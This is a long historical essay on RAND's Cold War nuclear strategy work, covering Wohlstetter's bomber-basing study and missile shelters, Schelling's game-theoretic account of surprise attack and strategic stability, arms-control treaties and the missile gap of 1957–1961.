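If 120 bombs were spread evenly over 30 home bases, four would hit each base, and each bomb would destroy ten or eleven aircraft. Buying more bombers is a poor answer to such an attack. If it still destroyed three-quarters of them, SAC would need 5,120 bombers to have 1,280 left.

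Losses would be high because the Air Force had laid out its bases for economy. Planes stood close together to save on paving, and the buildings stood near the point where a bomb would do the most damage to the planes. Eighteen of the home bases lay near a coast or the Canadian border and would have less than two hours' warning, and some would have less than one. SAC already had a plan to evacuate its aircraft, but these bases might not have enough time to carry it out.

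Under the Air Force's plan, the surviving bombers would then have flown overseas into greater danger. Five-sixths of the overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor, and the team thought evacuation was impossible at most of them. A few bombs could destroy most of the aircraft that reached these bases. If the enemy destroyed just half, 640 of the 1,280 survivors would remain.

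In their analysis, Wohlstetter and his colleagues tried hard to protect the overseas bases by adding radar, interceptors, blast protection and more space between aircraft. These measures raised the cost of each bomber by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each *surviving* bomber by 35 per cent. The share of bombers that survived must therefore have doubled, since 1.30 / 0.65 = 2.

They rejected this improved system too, because the enemy could cancel each improvement. If SAC doubled the number of its bases, the Soviet Union could send twice as many bombs, and if SAC parked its planes farther apart, the Soviet Union could use bigger bombs. A bomber's absence is much harder to counter, because a plane that spends two or three hours on a foreign airfield, at irregular times, will probably be gone when the bomb falls, however large the bomb is. The team suggested complicating an attack further with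 feints, dummy B-47s and more refuelling bases than the traffic needed.

The team tested this against two Soviet attacks on SAC, one with 30 bombs and 200 Tu-4 bombers and the other with 120 bombs and 400 Tu-4s. In the smaller attack, advanced overseas bases cost more than ground refuelling but less than air refuelling. In the larger one, they cost as much as air refuelling. The cost of the ground-refuelled system changed comparatively little between the two, which mattered because the team, by its own admission, did not reliably know what the Soviet Union would have in 1956.

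### What the Air Force adopted

The team recommended that SAC keep its bombers at home, well inside the radar network, and use overseas bases mainly for brief refuelling stops. They also wanted SAC to evacuate faster. Evacuation would start automatically when a statistical count of unidentified aircraft passed a threshold, set low enough to produce two or three false alarms a year, which would serve as practice. Vulnerable bases would always have skeleton crews on hand, and new taxiways would let ground staff tow away planes that could not fly.

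The RAND team gave the Air Force a first version of the study in March 1953 and spent months briefing officers, many of whom resisted it. A committee of the Air Staff, the headquarters staff in Washington, reported on the study on 1 September. By the end of the year the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion and begun to plan for it. When R-266 came out the following April, it called the old arrangement the "formerly programmed" system.

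R-266 gives several reasons to doubt the popular story that a logician noticed a danger SAC had missed and the Air Force rebuilt its whole system around his answer, although the dates are consistent with some influence. R-266 attributed the changes in the base system to the growing Soviet stockpile of bombs. It said that the Air Force's programme already had many elements of the study's preferred system and was "moving even closer" to it. SAC's heavy bombers were already due to operate from home and stage through overseas bases, and the Air Force had already chosen most of the overseas sites the team wanted.

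Others had also seen the danger. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a sequel by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen, lists several studies that bore on SAC's vulnerability, including one that the Air Defense Command finished in February 1953, a month before the RAND team's first report. Airmen had presumably thought about losing bombers on the ground, since Japanese aircraft had attacked American airfields in December 1941. The team's original contribution was to show that a cheap change in the use of bases would work better than expensive defences.

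SAC was slower to change than Air Force headquarters. RAND reported in 1956 that SAC still could not evacuate in time and that American radar still had large gaps. Its new report made about fifty recommendations, which would cost around 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. In 1958 SAC adopted one of them, under which bombers would take off on an uncertain warning and turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue. But in 1959, in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen were still complaining that the B-47s were "highly concentrated". They suggested dispersing the bombers at home on the model of Reflex, a SAC operation that kept small groups of bombers on alert at overseas bases. So SAC had not given up basing bombers abroad, and in 1960, in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter was still debating the subject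 with an Air Force general.

General Curtis LeMay, who led SAC from 1948 to 1957, expected to see the Soviets preparing an attack and to destroy their bombers before they took off. If he was right, SAC had much less need to survive a first blow. The RAND team argued in R-266 that SAC could not destroy the Soviet bomber force quickly, because it did not know where all the airfields were and Soviet crews, like SAC's, could evacuate. In 1956 the team added that an American president would need time to consult before ordering such an attack, and that SAC had to survive in the meantime. LeMay might have replied that a president who saw Soviet bombers fuelling would decide quickly, though no crisis ever tested this.

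Historians and RAND itself have described its influence differently. Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles*, titles his chapter on 1946 to 1961 "RAND in Opposition", which suggests that RAND did not run nuclear policy. In a volume for the fiftieth anniversary of its work with the Air Force, RAND said it could affect the service's "fundamental thinking". The work of Wohlstetter's team on the bomber bases was a real achievement, though probably a smaller one than in the legend. Most likely, the Air Force was already worried, the Soviet stockpile made the worry urgent, and the team supplied a worked-out alternative at the right moment.

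The advice was also easy to take, which helped. The preferred system used roughly as many bombers as the Air Force already planned to buy and somewhat fewer tankers, and it kept nearly all the overseas sites. Wohlstetter asked pilots only to keep their jets somewhere safer, whereas Paxson had asked them to accept old-fashioned aircraft.

### Why it worked

Choosing bases was one of the smaller problems that Hitch favoured. The bombers, the targets and the year were fixed, so the team could study how to base the aircraft without deciding what the United States wanted from a nuclear war.

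They also knew the Air Force's war plan, the layout of its bases, the reach of its radar and the official estimates of Soviet strength. In the acknowledgements, Wohlstetter thanked officers on the Air Staff and at SAC headquarters for their help. A second RAND team separately studied the vulnerability of bombers based in the United States and confirmed that part of the result. A clever civilian without a clearance might well have guessed that forward bases were dangerous, but he could not have known how many minutes of warning the base at Limestone, Maine, would get. Without such details, the Air Force would have found the general point much easier to ignore.

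In 1952 the analysts had no clear preference between operating bombers from overseas bases and only refuelling them there, but as the work went on they developed one by 1953. Many months of hostile briefings gave officers ample opportunity to find any mistakes.

### Shelters against missiles

R-266 made one wrong forecast, that long-range missiles would not change the importance of a bomber's range for another decade. The first American intercontinental missiles were ready for use in 1959. Wohlstetter and Hoffman, who had both helped write R-266, already warned in February 1954, in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, that evacuation, which was central to their plan for the 1950s, would be useless against Soviet missiles that gave three minutes' warning at best. They calculated that about 150 missiles could destroy more than 80 per cent of SAC's bombers.

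Their solution took advantage of the early missile's poor aim. Engineers measure accuracy by the "circular error probable", or CEP, the radius of the circle around the target in which half the missiles land. If R is the distance within which an explosion destroys a given plane, the chance that one missile destroys it is roughly

1 − (1/2)^((R/CEP)²).

The missile they considered had a CEP of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, and a warhead equal to 500,000 tons of TNT. Putting their figures into the formula gives:

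| Protection | R, in feet | Chance that one missile destroys the plane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,400 | About 47 per cent |
| Underground shelter, resisting 55 pounds per square inch | 3,600 | About 3 per cent |
| Extremely strong shelter | 600 | Less than 0.1 per cent |

Because the ratio is squared, cutting R to a fifth cuts the risk by much more than a factor of five. Moderate shelters would cost about $567,000 each. Wohlstetter and Hoffman estimated that a salvo of roughly 300 missiles would destroy 30 per cent of the medium bombers in moderate shelters, but only about 2 per cent of those in the strongest shelters. Nobody yet knew how to build the strongest shelters or what they would cost. In follow-up work with the team, the engineer Paul Weidlinger designed an underground missile silo to resist 200 pounds per square inch, when most people had thought the limit was 30 or 40.

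The same formula shows that shelters would work poorly against manned bombers. A bomber might drop a 25-megaton bomb with a CEP of 1,500 feet. R against even a very strong shelter would be 1,800 feet, and the chance of destruction would rise to 63 per cent. Wohlstetter and Hoffman therefore presented shelters as a defence against inaccurate missiles only. SAC would still need warning and evacuation against bombers, and better missiles would eventually make the shelters ineffective.

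### Could the Soviet Union have done it, and would it?

The estimate of 75 to 85 per cent losses depends on a Soviet attack that would have been very hard to carry out. The Tu-4 was a copy of the American B-29 and could reach the United States only by refuelling on the way or flying one way. Hundreds of crews would have had to cross the Arctic or the oceans and reach 30 bases before the alarm spread. By later unofficial estimates, the Soviet Union had about 150 nuclear weapons in 1954, when the team finished its report, and about 400 in 1956, the year the team was planning for. The 120 bombs in the larger attack would have been most of the 1954 stockpile and more than a quarter of the 1956 stockpile.

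Sceptics of American nuclear policy have made this complaint more generally. The Cato Institute (2013) argued that the case for keeping all three of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles exaggerated the Soviet ability to destroy American forces. In 1956 Wohlstetter's team defended its figures by noting that intelligence agencies had since raised their estimates of Soviet strength, but this shows only that the agencies had become more worried.

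The recommendation is better supported than the estimate, because ground refuelling was far cheaper than air refuelling whether or not the Soviet Union ever attacked. It also did better than the overseas operating bases in the smaller attack, which used a quarter as many bombs. The study acknowledged that overseas operating bases would look better if Soviet forces turned out to be much weaker than expected, but noted that SAC could convert refuelling bases to operating bases. Given how little anyone knew about Soviet forces in 1953, it was sensible to choose a system that worked tolerably whether they were strong or weak.

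R-266 does not estimate the probability that Soviet leaders *would* have attacked. Wohlstetter and Hoffman proposed that, unless the Russians were desperate or bungling, they would attack "if and only if" they were highly confident of destroying most of SAC. It is reasonable to think they would have needed that confidence, but doubtful that the opportunity would have been enough without a motive. The United States was much closer than the Soviet Union to having such an opportunity in the early 1950s, and it did not attack.

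Another limitation is that the team studied the cost of destroying 80 per cent of a large industrial target system, rather than what it would take to deter an attack. For that level of destruction, having only 240 bombers survive might be a disaster, but by Brodie's reasoning far fewer might be enough to deter. If SAC lost half of those 240 on overseas airfields and half of the rest to Soviet fighters, sixty would still arrive, each able to destroy much of a city. It is hard to see why a Soviet leader would have accepted that.

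Wohlstetter's team answered that surviving bombers might have no orders, fuel or crews, and that a second raid could hit them before they took off. RAND therefore described the remnants of an unprotected SAC as "relatively powerless". This is a fair warning against assuming that every surviving aircraft could retaliate. Still, Soviet planners could not have relied on that confusion, and they would have risked their own cities if they were wrong.

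The new basing plan still made sense. It was cheap, it did not threaten the Soviet Union any more than the old one, and it gave SAC less reason to act in haste during a false alarm. The trouble came when people used the same fears to argue for more expensive measures, as they did after Wohlstetter took his case to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in 1959. Buying hundreds of extra missiles required much better evidence about Soviet forces than moving bombers to safer airfields, which was worthwhile even if a Soviet attack was unlikely.

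## Thomas Schelling and the theory of strategic stability

SAC's practice of launching bombers on an uncertain warning made a surprise attack less attractive, but it raised the chance of a war that nobody had decided to start. When SAC's commander described the procedure to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and fire first. The same month, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told reporters that two bomber fleets, both launched by mistake or on suspicion, might meet over the Arctic and conclude that war had begun.

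The economist Thomas Schelling, on sabbatical from Yale, was then in London finishing a paper on the same danger, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). Dulles and Gromyko had recognized the problem independently, but Schelling worked out when mutual fear would lead to war and when it would die down.

### An economist of bargaining

Schelling was new to the subject. According to Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), his articles on bargaining in 1956 and on limited war in 1957 had caught RAND's attention, and he spent the summer of 1957 there as a consultant. His colleagues recommended a new textbook on game theory, and he spent about a hundred hours on it. He returned to RAND for a year in late summer 1958.

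In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) explained why the study of deterrence had room for civilian academics like him. Doctors and economists in government could draw on university departments, but the armed forces had no real academic counterpart. He found no scientific literature on deterrence comparable to that on smog. He also thought that applying force and exploiting the threat of it required different skills. Officers spent their careers on applying force, whereas deterrence was about the skilful *non-use* of military forces.

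This is a reasonable case for a hearing, though it is convenient for an economist because it treats strategy as a kind of bargaining. It also gives little weight to what officers know about whether they could carry out a threat. But the bargaining view was new to John Strachey, an experienced politician who had run Britain's War Office. He told Schelling that before reading the book he had not understood that conflict and common interest could exist in the same situation.

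Three of Schelling's ideas became standard.

A threat is more credible if the person making it has given up the option of backing down. A general who burns the bridges behind him cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this knows that advancing will mean a fight. It is harder to make a rival undo something he has already done than to deter him from doing it. If a driver parks across a road, the next driver to arrive must decide whether to collide with him. To make the parked driver move, the second driver would have to make himself unable to stop.

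Rivals who cannot negotiate may still reach a tacit agreement on a limit that both can recognise. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged nothing in advance, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. In a war, a river or a refusal to use any nuclear weapons can serve as a limit because it is similarly conspicuous. Allowing only small nuclear weapons is a much less obvious limit.

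Few people would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war over West Berlin, because it would be destroying itself. Schelling suggested threatening a *risk* of war instead, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Brodie's reasoning about retaliation applies here too. If a rival would lose 99 times as much in a war as he could gain by defying a demand, a risk just over 1 per cent is enough to deter him. The threatening side's expected loss is also only about 1 per cent of what it would lose in a certain war, so it might really run the risk. Schelling compared this to two people in a boat. If one threatens to capsize it, the other won't believe him, but he can still threaten the other by rocking it, since that might capsize it.

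The danger has to be partly outside the threatening government's control, or the rival will expect that government to stop in time. The rival also has to give way quickly, because a risk of 1 per cent a week adds up to about 41 per cent over a year.

### A game between two frightened states

Schelling's paper on surprise attack begins with a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

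The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen to two states. It gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | −100 |
| **Strike** | 8 | −80 |

Lasting peace is the best outcome for both. If the rival is going to wait, waiting is better by 2, but if the rival is going to strike, striking is better by 20. Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, and striking is worth 8(1 − p) − 80p. Striking is the better choice when

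8(1 − p) − 80p > 10(1 − p) − 100p

20p > 2(1 − p)

p > 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

So a government that prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack would still attack if it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its rival was about to. Schelling gave the general rule in a footnote. At the threshold,

p/(1 − p) = (cost of wrongly attacking)/(cost of wrongly waiting),

which here is 2/20. Daniel Ellsberg used a slightly simpler version of the table. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk" and argued that military planners should try to raise it.

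Protecting weapons is one way to do so. Suppose a country moves its missiles into underground silos, which reduces its loss from being struck while waiting from 100 to 85. Wrongly waiting is then only 5 worse than striking, so the condition for striking becomes 5p > 2(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 2/7, about 29 per cent. The country can now wait through an alarm that would previously have made it attack.

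The same silos also affect the rival's calculation, which was Ellsberg's main point. If the protected missiles can hit back, the value of a surprise attack to the rival might fall from 8 to −70. The rival would then lose 80 instead of 2 by attacking wrongly, so its threshold rises to 80 per cent.

| Whose forces are protected | Payoff for striking a waiting rival | Payoff for being struck while waiting | Threshold for striking |
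|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 8 | −100 | 9 per cent |
| One's own | 8 | −85 | 29 per cent |
| The rival's | −70 | −100 | 80 per cent |
| Both sides' | −70 | −85 | 94 per cent |

Most of the danger in the original game comes from the payoff of 8, which represents an attack so successful that the attacker is almost as well off as in peacetime. Brodie had argued in 1946 that a few surviving bombs could destroy cities, and anyone who agrees will assign a much lower payoff and worry less. Algebra cannot settle this disagreement, because the payoffs depend on facts about bombers, warning and command.

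Ellsberg used the example of unprotected American missiles in Europe to show that some weapons can be worse than useless. They would make an American first strike more damaging, but few would survive a Soviet one. The Soviet Union would therefore have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack. The United States stationed such missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey anyway.

Schelling was surprised to find that fear does not feed on itself in a game like this. If both sides know that the other has a 5 per cent chance of attacking through error or madness, waiting is worth 4.5 and striking 3.6, so both wait. Each can work out that the other will wait, so neither has anything further to fear. At 10 per cent, waiting is worth −1 and striking −0.8, so both strike, without a gradual spiral from peace to war.

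To get a spiral, he built a second model around warning systems. A system sensitive enough to catch every bomber will sometimes mistake seagulls for bombers. A frightened government makes its system more sensitive, which makes a mistaken attack more likely, and its rival sees this and does the same. Let a be the rise in the first side's chance of attacking by mistake for each one-point rise in the second side's, and let b be the reverse. An initial rise of one point on either side eventually becomes a rise of

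1/(1 − ab) points,

provided that ab is less than 1. If a and b are both 0.5, the total is about 1.3 points. If they are both 0.9, it is about 5.3. If ab reaches 1, the fear never settles down. Schelling called the first kind of system stable and the second explosive.

Schelling concluded from this that two similar countries might both be safer with no warning systems, the opposite of what RAND had been telling the Air Force. He also concluded that a rich country might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

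### Where the idea of stability came from

Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that Schelling brought the idea of stability from macroeconomics. Most strategists and historians have instead treated it as an obvious consequence of the logic of deterrence.

In the 1940s Schelling had built Keynesian models of the national economy, in which quantities such as income and spending keep adjusting to each other. He tested whether a model was stable by checking which of two curves crossed the other from below, and he later used the same test on the two states' chances of attacking by mistake. He also used the same terms for both. In 1946 he called an economic model "explosive" if it had no finite multiplier, meaning that a small push would never stop producing further changes. In 1958 he described his model of surprise attack as a "multiplier" system that could be stable or explosive.

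Wilson also traced the word "stability" through Albert Wohlstetter's papers. In November 1957, Wohlstetter attacked the belief in an automatic balance of terror without mentioning stability. In May 1958, a month after Schelling's draft reached RAND, Wohlstetter questioned the "stability" of that balance. In September he started to write that the balance was unstable, but crossed the word out and wrote "not automatic" instead, adding that it took great ingenuity to devise a stable equilibrium.

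Schelling learned from Wohlstetter in turn. His London paper did not distinguish between first and second strikes, but by December 1958 he was defining stability as a situation in which neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Within two years Kaufmann, Brodie and the Harvard political scientist Henry Kissinger had taken up the idea.

There are some complications. Schelling told Wilson that he saw no connection with his early economics. One assumption in his model, that each side expects the other to stand still, came from an old theory of competition between two firms. A few physicists had also begun to write about nuclear "stability" by 1956, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. (Game theory is not the answer either. Schelling won the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for his use of it, but he said that he had published the two works the committee stressed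 most before he knew any.)

Wilson's evidence is strong on the mathematics and on how the word "stability" reached Wohlstetter. He is less convincing when he suggests that stability may be little more than the product of a borrowed model. The threshold of 1 in 11 involves no macroeconomics, and RAND had been recommending better-protected bombers for years. Schelling's training more likely gave him confidence that the system would settle again after a shock. Nobody had evidence for that, and the Keynesian models did badly in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together.

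### From theory to treaties

In July 1958 the Soviet government accepted President Eisenhower's proposal for a conference of experts on surprise attack, to be held in Geneva that autumn. RAND wrote background papers and supplied part of the American delegation. Wohlstetter helped direct this work and wrote "The Delicate Balance of Terror" while doing so. The conference ended in December without an agreement.

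It had more effect on the civilians' own thinking. Disarmers had generally assumed that fewer weapons meant less danger. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling argued that a government could improve its own military position by working with its enemy to prevent surprise attacks. On this view, an agreement that allowed more missiles might be better than one that allowed fewer, if the extra missiles were harder to destroy.

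Wilson has since attacked this change of aim in his book *Strange Stability*. According to Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he argues that the scientists who advised on arms control looked progressive but protected the existing military establishment and closed off more radical change. He is right that the theory gave governments a respectable reason to keep large arsenals, but it is much less clear that the Soviet and American governments would otherwise have given them up.

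Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the new approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which grew out of a summer study and a faculty seminar at Harvard and MIT. They thought both superpowers were partly trapped by their military technology and might fight a war neither wanted. Gavin reports in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that members of the new Kennedy administration received the book within weeks of the inauguration. That May, a panel led by Schelling reported to John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, on war by accident, miscalculation or surprise attack.

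So the civilians undoubtedly had access to officials. It is harder to show that they were responsible for particular agreements.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, fits Schelling's theory well, because a leader who can explain an accident quickly may lower the other side's estimate of p. But Schelling was only one of several people who had proposed such a link, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, had been campaigning publicly for one since 1960. The need for it was clear without any theory after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when urgent messages took hours to arrive.

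The agreements of 1972 match the theory better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites, and a companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Limiting defences follows from the theory because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that had already been hit, which would make striking first more tempting.

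Gavin accepts that Schelling and his colleagues arguably supplied the ideas behind these agreements. But declassified records show that President Richard Nixon, who signed them, wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe the main principles of stability theory. Kissinger had written about a "stable equilibrium" in 1960, but as Nixon's national security adviser he told a meeting that political conditions, not the arms race, had caused every crisis. After 1972 the United States spent heavily on accurate missiles suited to destroying Soviet forces, such as the MX and the Trident D-5. The civilians probably influenced how officials argued about the treaties more than why Nixon signed them.

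### The imperfect calculator

Critics have often accused Schelling of treating governments as single, rational minds. He did begin by assuming that both sides calculate consciously and consistently. He defended this assumption as a productive way to build a theory but admitted that the result might be a caricature of how people behave.

He also described governments in a way that most of his critics would accept. He wrote that even a government with cool-headed leaders was an imperfect decision system, because its officials had different values and its choices in a crisis might depend on who was in the room. Orders and radar could also go wrong. His idea of threats that leave something to chance depends on these failings, since nobody would fear that a perfectly controlled state might lose control.

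The weakness in Schelling's practical proposals is that he wrote as if a government could raise the risk of losing control by a small, suitable amount and the enemy would interpret the increase correctly. Nixon's government tried something like this during the 1973 Middle East war, when it put American nuclear forces on alert as a signal. In *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Gavin says that Soviet records show the message did not get through. If so, the United States took whatever risk the alert involved without gaining anything.

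In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling set out his advice in a paper that Kennedy took home for the weekend. He argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war, and that destroying targets was incidental. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president.

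Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official who had worked on national security since the 1940s, was not impressed. He later said that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. Sooner or later, he thought, somebody would stop sending messages and take the advantage of a first strike.

Schelling's own theory supports Nitze's side of this argument. A demonstration shot raises each side's estimate of the chance that the other is about to attack, which is safe only if both sides have high thresholds for attacking first. In 1961 American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, so Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that theirs would be destroyed on the ground. Schelling was recommending a risky signal before the forces were secure enough to make the risk tolerable.

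### Stability or advantage

Gavin regards the Berlin paper as part of a deeper contradiction. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling and Halperin wanted to reduce the risk of an unintended war, but in *The Strategy of Conflict* Schelling explained how to exploit that risk. Gavin thinks Schelling never reconciled the two, and traces both the arms control treaties and the graduated bombing of North Vietnam to these ideas. Wilson's account suggests how Schelling could have believed both without contradicting himself, though that would not make his position safe. If he thought of deterrence as a stable system, like the economies he had once modelled, he could expect it to survive a deliberate shock.

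Gavin also argues that the strategists relied on bad history. They believed that railway timetables and mobilisation plans had dragged Europe into war in 1914, whereas most historians now think that political leaders made deliberate choices. They remembered Pearl Harbor as coming without warning, although American and Japanese leaders had known for months that war was likely. He finds little evidence that accidents or surprise attacks, driven mainly by military considerations, have been a primary cause of modern wars.

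A defender of Schelling can answer that no government before the 1950s had to decide within minutes whether its forces were about to be destroyed. The absence of accidental wars in the age of railways is weak evidence about an age of missiles, and Gavin accepts that the new weapons left governments much less time to decide. His criticism is stronger against the idea that military technology was the *main* cause of danger. Japan's attack caught the fleet by surprise, but it arose from a political dispute that different diplomacy might have settled.

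Governments also kept seeking an advantage that was useless or dangerous according to the theory. Castillo (2021), in a roundtable on Brendan Green's book *The Revolution that Failed*, notes that scholars increasingly doubt whether the great powers' ability to destroy each other made their relations stable. The advice may still have been good, and governments may have wasted money and run needless risks by ignoring it.

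But the United States had at least one good reason to want more than stability. It had promised to defend West Germany, partly to keep the West Germans from building their own bomb. The promise was hard to believe if the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, so American planners wanted weapons that could hit Soviet forces first. Such weapons lower the Soviet threshold for striking. A two-player game without allies omits this problem, and a president who followed it might have had calmer relations with Moscow but led West Germany to build nuclear weapons.

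In Gavin's account, a political settlement ended the Berlin crisis. By 1963 the United States had committed to keeping West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had stopped demanding that the Western powers leave West Berlin. They reached this understanding while the United States still had a large nuclear advantage, and their relations worsened again in the 1970s, after they had formally accepted something closer to nuclear equality. Gavin does not blame stability for the later decline, but he warns people who want to apply the theory to new technologies that what states want may matter more than what their weapons can do. The 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction similarly applies deterrence to AI.

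## The missile gap, 1957–1961

Schelling and Ellsberg worked out what a frightened government should do if it has a fair idea of its rival's forces, but the American government lacked such an idea between 1957 and 1961. Its intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have dozens or hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the middle of 1961, when it actually had about four. RAND's analysts used such forecasts to calculate whether SAC would survive an attack.

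### Sputnik and the Gaither report

The Soviet Union first flew an ICBM successfully in August 1957, two months after the first American Atlas missile failed in flight. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021).

On 7 November a committee named after H. Rowan Gaither, the chairman of RAND's board, gave President Eisenhower a secret report. RAND's Herman Kahn was a consultant to the committee. Eisenhower had asked for a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, but the committee went well beyond that. It warned that Soviet missiles might leave SAC almost completely vulnerable by 1959, and it proposed raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Newspapers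 had published the report's main points by December.

In August 1958 John F. Kennedy, a senator with presidential ambitions, warned of a dangerous "gap" that would be at its worst from 1960 to 1964 (Kennedy 1958, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). He quoted James Gavin, a recently retired lieutenant general, who called it the "missile-lag period". Kennedy and Gavin had thus raised the alarm publicly before RAND's best-known contribution appeared.

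### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

RAND issued Albert Wohlstetter's paper in November 1958, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959. According to an essay excerpted by the bookseller AbeBooks, he wrote it because he was frustrated with the Air Force after leading a large RAND project for more than a year.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. He thought nearly everyone held it, including Churchill, Blackett, Kissinger and the leaders of both American parties. He argued that they counted weapons before an attack when they should have asked what would survive it. They also assumed what he called "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", attacks that would suit the defender, such as a mass of bombers flying over the Arctic through the American radar line.

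To strike back, a force has to clear six hurdles:

| Hurdle | A weapon that might fail there |
|---|---|
| Operate for years in peacetime, safely and affordably | Missiles driven around on European roads |
| Survive the attack | Unsheltered bombers, against missiles from submarines |
| Receive a decision to retaliate | Polaris submarines, if the enemy jams long-distance radio |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | B-47s, which need tankers or foreign bases |
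| Get past the enemy's defences | Small missiles that carry few decoys |
| Destroy the target in spite of shelters | Inaccurate missiles with small warheads |

Losses at these hurdles multiply. Take 2,000 bombers, and suppose that a tenth survive, half of those receive orders, four-fifths of the rest have enough fuel and half of the remainder get past the defences:

2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40.

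(The numbers are invented. Wohlstetter gave no such total.) Shelters could reduce the damage further. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons would kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. It would take about sixty if the city had good blast shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock.

He used the same reasoning against the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even a well-sheltered bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving. With a thousand missiles aimed at each bomber, that follows if a single missile has only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying it:

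(1 − 0.014)^1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000.

This disposes of Rovere's example, but the United States had nearly 2,000 bombers.

Wohlstetter argued that even forty hydrogen bombs might not deter the Soviet Union, which had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders faced a spreading revolt or a disastrous defeat abroad, or expected an American attack, they might decide that striking first was the smaller risk. He was right that deterrence depends on the alternatives to attacking. His comparison with the war is weaker, because Stalin had not chosen those losses and the country had suffered them over four years.

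Wohlstetter used Blackett as an example of how secrecy handicapped outsiders. In 1956 Blackett thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb light enough for an ICBM. American scientists had already worked out how, so Blackett's calculations about attacks on bomber bases were wrong. A security clearance did help in this case, but Wohlstetter's own clearance also gave him access to forecasts of Soviet missile strength that were wrong.

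### An argument with a general

Wohlstetter was especially critical of Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles the United States was sending to its allies. They stood in the open, used liquid oxygen that crews could not keep in them for long, and could be fired only if two governments agreed. The Soviet Union could also deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power to nearby bases as it could to the United States.

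Major General Dale O. Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, defended overseas bases in *Air Force* magazine in December 1959. As Wohlstetter summarised him, Smith argued that the bases gave the Soviets an insoluble timing problem. If the Soviets hit the overseas bases first, the explosions would warn the United States. If they wanted every missile to land at once, they would have to fire at America first, because it was farther away. American crews overseas could then fire before the Soviets had launched anything at them.

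Wohlstetter checked the times in a reply, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (1960). He took Smith's own example, an attack from Vladivostok on Okinawa and on an air base near San Francisco:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A missile leaves for San Francisco |
| 11 | Radar in Alaska can first detect it |
| 14 | A second missile leaves for Okinawa |
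| 24 | Both land |

The Americans would have three minutes to interpret the signal, decide on war, send the order, launch from Okinawa and hit Vladivostok. The flight alone would take much longer. If the Soviets fired the first missile from eastern Siberia, the time would fall to two minutes. The Soviets could also arrange for all their missiles to cross the radar lines at the same time, in which case hitting Okinawa would give no extra warning.

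Wohlstetter objected even more strongly to firing missiles on a radar signal, since nobody could call them back. He could quote General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, in support. Power had told Congress that the blips might vanish two or three minutes later and that the missiles would have to "ride out the attack".

Wohlstetter needed only public information to win the exchange. But everyone in the debate assumed a large Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union put its first ICBM on duty in January 1960 and had two by the end of the year.

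### From several hundred to four

Daniel Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and might have them by 1959 if they rushed. He also recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviets had four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, while the United States had about forty.

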